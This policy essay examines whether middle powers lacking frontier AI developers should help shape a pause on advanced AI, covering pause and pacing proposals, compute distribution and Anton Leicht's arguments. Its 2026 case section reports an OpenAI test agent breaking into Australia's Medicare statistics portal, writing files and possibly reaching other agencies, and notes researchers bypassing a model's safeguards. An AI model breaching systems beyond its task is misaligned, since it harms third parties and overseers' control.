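# Whether middle powers without frontier AI developers should have a role in a pause on advanced AI

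## What a pause on advanced AI would be, and which countries count as middle powers

A pause on advanced AI would be an agreement to stop making the most capable AI models more capable, for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. Almost every company that would have to stop is American or Chinese, but people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. The American and Chinese governments could decide on a pause between themselves, or other countries, especially middle powers, could have some part in the decision. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight.

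### What it takes to build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A frontier developer is a company or state body able to train models at or near that level. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are close behind. Because the best models keep improving, a developer that makes no progress for a year drops out of the category.

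A model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training consists of running huge amounts of text and other data through it and nudging the numbers until the outputs improve. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which people measure either in chips or in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. It also takes data centres to house the chips, and staff who know what to try. In Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, an analysis of models from the period of GPT-4, hardware came to 47–67% of the development cost, research staff to 29–49% and energy to the small remainder. (Epoch AI is a research institute, and most of the public numbers on this subject come from it.)

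The sums have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front. The European Union and its member states have offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven AI "gigafactories", according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend that much in under four months.

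AI developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A pause that limited only the size of final runs would therefore not restrict most of this work.

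### Pausing, pacing and a conditional ban

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause under which nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs and deployments. Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping the agreement, would include tracking chips and inspecting data centres, chip factories and developers.

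The effect of a pause depends heavily on where it sets the limit. A limit at the level of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, would have held back one or two leading developers that year. Every frontier developer has long since passed that level, so the same limit today would stop all of them at once.

Pacing is milder than a pause. The term comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for companies to slow their capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law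 is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and "other democratic governments" would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Japan and Canada would be among the democratic governments, while the Gulf states, which have some of the largest planned data centres outside America, would presumably be among the authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Anthropic CEO Amodei's call for a slowdown (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Amodei has also suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argues that an extra year or two now would be worth having.

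A conditional ban instead rules out a particular product. In October 2025, signatories of a Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers could build it safely and keep control of it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The preamble, as reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Developers could keep improving models that fall short of this. The boundary would be hard to police because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. It is also unclear whether the buy-in must come from American voters or from everyone.

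### Where the compute is

An often-repeated estimate puts 75% of AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. It appears in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion piece in favour of a slowdown, and in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, which puts the EU at under 5% and all other countries at 5%. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, so they were well over a year old by the autumn of 2026. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch's data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because so little information gets out.

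Epoch AI has produced better figures by using customs records to work out where AI chips end up. According to the October 2026 entry in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

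China's share of computing power in particular depends on what is counted. Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which covers chips sold up to the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes a Chinese engineer who puts China's share of computing capacity in general at 21% and the United States' at 46%.

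The customs data leave about 18% for countries other than the United States and China. That is more than China's share, but it overstates these countries' role in frontier AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to an Oxford University count cited by GZERO Media. Many AI chips are also not used for frontier AI, and Epoch AI estimates that the top developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. Poleg added up the estimated training compute of frontier models by country, using Epoch's database as of August 2026, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

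### Which countries are middle powers

There is no agreed list of middle powers. Brookings mainly means Europe, Japan and South Korea. When President Macron of France called for a "third way" in September 2026, he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment. For a pause, it is more useful to ask what a country has that developers need, which varies a great deal.

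Some countries make chips or the equipment to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, according to Chatham House. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea is strong in the memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan in materials and production equipment.

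Others host large data centres. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with several US companies. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* lists Malaysia and India as hubs too.

A large market is a different kind of asset. The EU has few frontier AI assets, and Keynes notes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* that one of the 64 top language models is European. But American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to the EU's customers. India and Brazil also have large markets.

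Many states have little or no part in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) surveys 47 countries and territories and splits the chain into 14 layers, from raw materials to finished services. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe have firms in only one or two layers. Such a country may still have diplomatic influence. Several countries fit more than one description. South Korea, for example, makes memory chips, trains its own models and has plans for a three-gigawatt data centre.

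Liu and Turobov also distinguish between the companies based in a country and the activity on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory accounts for four. Neither having the companies nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control.

Britain is the most awkward case to classify because Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, has its headquarters in London but is American-owned. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a sale that Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss. A British government could legislate for the staff in London, but not for Google's managers and data centres in the United States.

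The French company Mistral has strong government backing and trains its own models, but they are not at the frontier. Brookings describes the company's growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and its best models do not match the American and Chinese leaders. The United Kingdom, France and South Korea are all middle powers under the definition above, but a pause would interrupt more frontier work in London than in Paris or Seoul.

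### Stake, leverage and standing

A country's stake is how much it could gain or lose depending on whether a pause happens and how it is designed. Its leverage is its ability to change what developers and their home governments do. Its standing is its claim to be consulted or represented, regardless of its leverage. A country can have one of these without the others, though people often argue as if one implied another.

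A country can have a stake in decisions about advanced AI without having any leverage over them. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Users in other countries lost a tool they relied on, and their governments had no say in it.

The Netherlands has leverage because chipmakers cannot easily do without ASML's machines. Hosting hardware gives a country less leverage than one might expect. Malaysia has large data centres, but on 1 December 2026 its trade minister told Parliament "We do not even know who is importing these chips" and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

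Kenya makes no advanced chips and trains no frontier models, but it has some standing because it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes alongside Japan, France and the EU. Taiwan is in nearly the opposite position. Frontier AI depends heavily on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so a treaty open only to UN members would exclude it.

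Standing is the vaguest of the three ideas. It can rest on formal membership of a body or on the principle that people affected by a decision should have a voice in it. People disagree about whether a large stake is enough to earn standing, and the definition of the term does not settle the question.

### What a role could consist of

A "role" in a pause could mean any of the following, and a country might have several of them or only one.

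- Signing, which makes a country a party to the agreement. PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign. The United States and China could also begin with a text of their own and invite others later.
- Being bound, which means having to stop or restrict something at home. For a country with no frontier developer this may cost little at first. It can also happen without a signature: American export rules already reach some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.
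- Voting on where the limit sits, which training runs may go ahead and when the pause ends.
- Inspecting, either by sending experts to check data centres and developers abroad or by letting inspectors in.
- Supplying chips, machines, electricity or information about where the hardware went, and being willing to withhold them from anyone who breaks the agreement.
- Convening, as Britain did when it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. A host has some influence over the agenda and the guest list, but it cannot make anyone agree.
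- Enforcing, for example by blocking exports, closing an illegal data centre or prosecuting a company. A government needs to know what is on its territory before it can do much of this.

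## The argument that countries without frontier developers should stay out

Most of the case for middle powers leaving a pause to others rests on four arguments, which people tend to conflate.

1. A pause stops only those who build frontier models, and most middle powers have nobody who does. They would give up nothing, so they have little stake in the matter and no reason to take part.
2. Only the American and Chinese governments can make frontier developers stop, and neither will take direction from abroad. Middle powers have no leverage, so any effort they put into a pause is wasted.
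3. Negotiations slow down as more parties join, and AI is moving fast. The countries with frontier developers could cover nearly all frontier work by themselves, so they should negotiate alone.
4. Middle powers mostly need access to the best models and protection from their misuse. Their ministers and campaigners have limited time, and limited credit in Washington, so they should spend both on those needs.

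Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the most developed argument about leverage and priorities. But he does not think middle powers have little at stake, and his writing against pauses contains one of the better reasons for including more countries.

### Having nothing to give up

The argument about stake is a reconstruction, because nobody prominent seems to defend it in its pure form. The closest view is the "conventional wisdom" that Leicht describes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, that the policies of the United States and perhaps China matter above all else. That view is about who has influence rather than who has a stake, and Leicht thinks it is only partly true.

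Having little to give up by signing is, if anything, a reason to sign, and it doesn't mean that the outcome matters little to a country. A country downstream of a foreign dam, for example, has no dam to give up, but it cares a good deal about how the engineers upstream run theirs.

Leicht thinks middle powers have a great deal at stake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he expects criminals and terrorists to target rich populations whose governments have been slow to prepare. If AI displaces American workers, he argues, the US government can tax the companies that gain and redistribute the money, but a middle power whose workers lose out to American companies can do little. He also thinks the uneven spread of AI could set off wars, because a government with a temporary advantage may decide to use it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that countries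 without frontier models will by default "capture all the risk" and very little of the benefit. Winter-Levy writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that many governments share this fear, especially since the American directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

Countries without frontier developers do have something to give up. A pause would reduce demand for Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. Leicht expects an indefinite pause to crash the American stock market, and foreign investors would presumably share the losses.

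### The option of building a frontier model later

Some middle powers might also want to build frontier models of their own one day. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes that they do it together. It uses the term "AI bridge powers" for countries with real talent, data and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country now has two bad choices. It can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may withhold the best versions or change the terms, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind.

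The blueprint's answer is to pool resources, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so a group of countries can share an expense that none could afford alone. The group's greatest strength is talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The group is much weaker in computing power, since the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 7% as much as it did in October 2025.

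Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. In *The Moonshot*, written in June 2026 just after the American directive, Leicht estimates that the whole undertaking would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
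| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy, power generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that his chip and data-centre figures could be far off. Still, his total looks more realistic than the blueprint's tens of billions. The blueprint estimates the cost of single training runs and single clusters, in the hope that clever research bets will spare the group from matching American scale. Leicht assumes that the only method known to work is the expensive one. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $160 billion over four years on compute and infrastructure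 alone.

Leicht does not expect anyone to do this. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unreliable members because each values its own relationship with Washington, and the American government could buy off the others one at a time. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "not sold" on the project for now, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price.

How a pause would affect this option depends on where it sets the limit. Under PauseAI's GPT-4 limit, American and Chinese companies would still own the stronger models they have already trained, which would nearly freeze the current ranking of countries. If the limit were set at the level of today's best models, the leaders could not advance and a coalition could catch up with them. The leaders have little reason to prefer that limit, so a government that hopes to build its own models later has good reason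 to want a say in setting it.

A pause would also weaken the case for spending $500 billion on the project. Leicht's argument for it assumes that the frontier keeps moving away from everyone else, and that being a few months behind becomes ruinous. If the frontier stopped moving, a middle power could get some of the same security for much less.

### Leicht on why outside pressure fails

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* addresses the AI safety movement, by which Leicht means the funders, researchers and policy groups that worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He says they have treated middle powers mainly as a way to influence the United States and China. They have pushed for regulation in the EU and Britain, asked governments to lobby Washington and Beijing, looked for ways to apply pressure, and collected support for a treaty.

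Leicht's main example of failure is the EU's AI Act. In theory, the Brussels effect gives the Act influence abroad: a company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and since it won't build a separate model for Europe, the rules affect how it develops AI everywhere. But the EU has delayed enforcement several times, and Leicht expects that as soon as a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will get the American government to intervene. He concedes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI is an effective way to implement the Act's safety provisions, but doubts that it adds much to SB 53, California's transparency law.

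Leicht is harsher about international efforts. He suspects that most of the powerful people who decide on AI have never heard of the call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, which campaigners regard as an achievement. He sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He credits only one plan with being honest about what it would take, a proposal by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI for a coalition of middle powers, but he thinks it is politically impossible because every member would benefit from defecting.

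He also doesn't expect things to improve. Rules with effects abroad work best when they attract little attention. EU officials, for example, could entrench the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, before opposition formed. AI is now too prominent for that. American politicians watch for foreign attempts to regulate American companies, and European governments have to fear retaliation.

The argument also holds that these attempts do damage. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as "European-style". In the middle powers, safety advocates struggle to persuade governments that feel poor and exposed to use their scarce influence for the whole world's benefit. Leicht complains that advocates have been lukewarm about European data centres because Europe might become another competitor in the race. Such positions make it harder for them to get a hearing on other subjects. The movement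 also has limited talent and money, so he wants it to help middle powers with national AI strategies and defences against misuse.

A lot of this is persuasive, particularly on the Brussels effect, but it is mostly advice to campaigners about where to work. A government that receives a draft treaty faces a different decision, and it could sign without ever having tried to pressure Washington. Leicht's point about the national interest is also weaker if the risks are as large as safety advocates believe, since avoiding a catastrophe would then be in every country's interest. He acknowledges this in a footnote, and answers that nobody has got very far in persuading governments of it.

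### How much leverage middle powers have

Leicht makes an exception for countries with important positions in the chip supply chain, which he says have "real leverage". He thinks using it would be economic suicide, though a desperate government might do so anyway. An embargo to stop American companies is an extreme use of that leverage. Helping to enforce an agreement that Washington and Beijing had already made would be much less dangerous, because neither would have cause to retaliate.

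Campaigners in Britain and Canada also reply that even one sympathetic government would transform their prospects. It would bring diplomats, intelligence services, a budget and seats in international bodies (Canada, for instance, is a founding member of NATO), and the groups now working for a pause have nothing comparable. This is a good answer to the claim that a middle power could add nothing, but a weaker one to Leicht. His examples of failure include the EU, which has far greater resources than Canada and still struggles to enforce its own law on American companies.

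Middle powers could do more by acting together, and Brookings expects that this would at least preserve some of their technological independence. But Elbridge Colby, the American under secretary of defense for policy, wrote in July 2026 that they have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. Colby is not neutral, since a united bloc would be a nuisance to his government, but Leicht's doubts about Britain, Japan and South Korea support his claim. Such countries could probably agree on a text more easily than on a joint threat, because a text does not require any of them to risk American protection.

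Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, takes an intermediate view in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). He thinks middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can "convene, draft, and legitimise" standards that rivals would never propose to each other. Beijing would look for a trick in a limit that Washington suggested, but both could accept the same limit from Australia without seeming to give way.

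Amir does not believe a pause would work, because each side would have to slow down without being able to confirm that the other had. He argues that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a reactor. He proposes that middle powers instead draft rules that benefit a country whether or not its rivals follow them. One such rule would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, since an army whose systems escalate by themselves endangers itself first. Another would set up a crisis line for when an automated system raises a false alarm.

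This makes his drafting role harder to carry over to a pause. Neutral wording helps when both sides already want the rule and are embarrassed to ask for it. With a pause, each side wants the other to stop and fears being cheated, and a well-drafted Australian text would not change that. It could usefully settle smaller matters in advance at little cost, such as how to define a training run or what counts as an incident, so that negotiators would not have to start from nothing after an accident. Amir may also be too pessimistic about inspection, because much of the computing power is in a limited number of very large data centres.

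### Whether fewer parties would go faster

Leicht wrote *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026, shortly after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction in the United States. He argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause.

He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge, visible data centres, so it can't get far ahead of the hardware. Several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause would put all of this at risk. He expects Congress to pass a pause backed by people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, with safety advocates among the weakest of its supporters. Facing an election, this coalition would take the quick win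 of a national moratorium and put off the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, possibly under an authoritarian government.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, argues that the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the situation, and that Leicht wrongly treats it as drawing a new hand of cards. Leicht called this criticism fair in his response, but he thinks that the companies and their financing would not survive a pause, and that others would then look for methods that need less hardware and are easier to hide. The reply also predicts that American security officials would resist a pause by the United States alone, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht objects that the officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, but lack the power or interest to defeat it. He seems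 right that nobody should count on that happening.

The Sanders bill would ban exports of American AI chips to any country without comparable laws to protect people from AI's dangers, protect workers and protect the environment, according to a summary from the senator's office. Middle powers would have to pass such laws or lose their supply of American chips, and they would have no part in writing the American law they had to match.

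If a pause by one country fails because development moves abroad, a pause needs a treaty. Leicht thinks a treaty would be slow, because the United States lacks the influence over its allies and the hard leverage over China to push one through, and the countries concerned have very different views of AI and of America. This supports keeping the talks to a few parties. But he also argues that a single country outside the agreement could ruin it by becoming a haven for data centres and then for frontier development. That country would have a financial motive, because investors would need somewhere to go, and perhaps a political one, because defying an unpopular America wins votes.

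This is consistent with what Leicht wrote in January, because a middle power may be unable to make the United States start a pause and still be able to undermine one that has started. The American and Chinese governments could sign an agreement in a month, and the paused work could reappear in the Gulf or Southeast Asia a few years later. How quickly that happened would depend on the supply of chips. The United States could cut off new exports, but Leicht points out that companies could gather existing chips in one place and that supply chains move over time.

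As a compromise, the two big powers could agree on a text and then invite everyone else to join, which would keep the first round small. The holdout problem would return in the second round, though, when governments that had no say in the terms could demand major concessions in return for accepting them. It would make sense to consult early with the countries most likely to become havens, which are far fewer than the members of the United Nations.

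The number of parties is not holding up talks at present. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that industry would first have to agree on what a slower pace means and how to check it, and that the American government would then have to want it. President Trump had indicated that he was not interested. China's foreign ministry described Anthropic's call for pacing as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks its position may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describes Chinese technology and policy circles as more sceptical than hostile.

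The United States and China also face an obstacle that doesn't involve other countries. Leicht thinks a pause on frontier development alone would be lopsided, because frontier AI is one of the few things the United States does much better than China. He said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from later in 2026, that Washington would need concessions on Chinese chipmaking in return, and that verifying them would be extraordinarily difficult. He allowed in the same interview that there could be "a good version" of a modest, coordinated slowdown, but he still rejected an indefinite halt.

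### Access and resilience first

Many people who study middle powers share Leicht's priorities. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race these countries can win is to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* puts guaranteed access to frontier models first and joint development second. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends, among other strategies, specialising in one part of the supply chain or aligning with a superpower. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said at a Carnegie panel in May 2026 that countries simply have to negotiate access to American technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race*, 2026).

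Leicht's preferred method is for countries to trade computing power for access to frontier models. American developers are short of capacity to run their models, so a country would offer to get a data centre of about one gigawatt built within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later wanted to restrict exports, the developer would lobby for an exemption to protect its contract.

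Campaigning for a pause could spoil such a deal. American negotiators already bring unrelated subjects into technology talks, and they raised food safety standards when Britain was working out a technology agreement with the United States. OpenAI later backed away from its part of the data-centre plans, citing energy prices and copyright. Calling for a halt to frontier training would not strengthen a government's position in such talks.

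But the conflict is smaller than it looks. The slowdown that Leicht could accept would shift some computing power from training new models to running existing ones, which is what a country that imports AI wants. It would also give governments, which he says are behind, more time to prepare. The amount of attention required varies too. Leading a coalition against American wishes would occupy a foreign ministry for years, while commenting on a draft or sending two experts to a working group would not. Small campaign groups do have to choose between pause work and resilience work, but the British or Japanese government can manage some of both.

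Access deals also last only as long as the American government tolerates them. Winter-Levy recounts that Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June directive. Leicht gives the episode little weight as a test of his approach, because American customers lost the public model too, so nobody broke a promise of equal treatment. That is true, but a hospital or bank that had come to depend on the model would still have lost it.

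Resilience also has limits. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it to defenders first, so they can repair the flaws before criminals get the model. Leicht told ChinaTalk that this does not work for a model that is good at designing pathogens. No government will develop 100,000 vaccines and stockpile 500 million doses of each before the release date. Against that kind of model, a middle power's safety depends mostly on what the developer and its home government decide to build and release.

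## Harm that crossed borders in 2026: the Medicare breach and the suspended Anthropic models

In June 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. A week earlier, the American government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Australia has no frontier developer and had no part in the decisions behind either event. Both events suggest that countries like Australia have a significant stake in frontier AI.

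### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's system was an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The company told ABC News that its models had been looking up facts and statistics about Australia for "an internal evaluation" (*'Extreme concern'*, 2026). This agent was researching medical spending.

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance scheme. The following timeline uses Australian time.

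- 19 June: the agent breaches the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
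- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a weakness.
- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office.
- 24 September: Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, has announced the breach in New York, where it is still the 23rd.

OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. In *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company said it hadn't known before August. She suspects the review began because of the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which also concerned governments at the United Nations that September. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, went to California in early September to meet Sam Altman and discuss working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards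 push*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then.

The damage was small. The portal holds figures on subjects such as immunisation and organ donors, but only as totals that don't identify anyone, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website*. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent also wrote files to an internal server. It may have reached the systems of three other bodies, which TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* identifies as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

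Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach. In November he still called it "completely unacceptable", but described its direct implications as "minor". That description seems fair, because the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, and many of those must have concerned something more serious than access to health statistics.

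The breach is weak evidence that frontier AI has already done Australia much harm, but better evidence that a country can be harmed without doing anything to invite it. Services Australia hadn't bought the agent or agreed to take part in a test. It had a website, as every government does. An agent that behaved the same way could have got into a system that holds individual records or keeps a hospital running.

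### What Australia plans to do

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone about them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

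On 10 November the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would test the models. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

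It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One is that agencies consider new criminal offences, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that didn't take reasonable steps to avoid harm its model caused. That offence would address the problem that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no existing law, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When a journalist asked Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had escaped charges, he didn't answer directly.

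The proposed duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of a parliamentary committee's final report. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, and suggests that developers that train models offshore could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend heavily on what American evaluators can see and are allowed to share.

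A company could also leave the Australian market and escape many of the duties while its test agents could still reach Australian websites, so market access gives Australia little leverage against this kind of harm. Australia would also risk a quarrel with Washington, which has already objected to its social media rules as "censorship", according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Leicht predicts that developers will ask the American government to step in once foreign rules become a burden. That hasn't been tested here yet, because the companies have so far welcomed the least burdensome part of the plan.

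### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports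 that, by several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

The order took effect immediately and, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, Americans lost both models too. The company's older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of that, though it did train a new safeguard to block the method. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after losing it. At the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for other partners,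 including the foreign ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Foreign governments whose banks and ministries wanted the model back had no formal way to speed up the process or to argue that the order was too broad.

The suspension probably did little immediate harm abroad. Fable had been out for only three days, so few people can have depended on it, and they could go back to their previous model. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific, but there seem to be no figures for losses abroad. If the danger had been real, the order would also have protected foreigners as well as Americans. The more lasting harm is probably that foreign buyers now know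 they can lose access to an American model because of a letter sent on a Friday evening.

Amir, in his Australian Institute of International Affairs article, treats the episode as evidence that halts don't work, since rival systems could already do what had worried the government. This is a good argument against halting one company's product, but a weaker one against a pause that covers all the frontier developers, because such a pause is meant to avoid that problem.

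The suspension also differed from most proposed pauses because it stopped Anthropic from offering two finished models but not from training their successors. A pause on development would leave customers with the models they have and delay better ones. Foreign users would lose less on the first day than they did under the suspension, but possibly more over several years. If an agreement did restrict existing models, other countries would want notice, time for hospitals and banks to switch, and a return date that didn't depend on nationality, none of which the June order provided.

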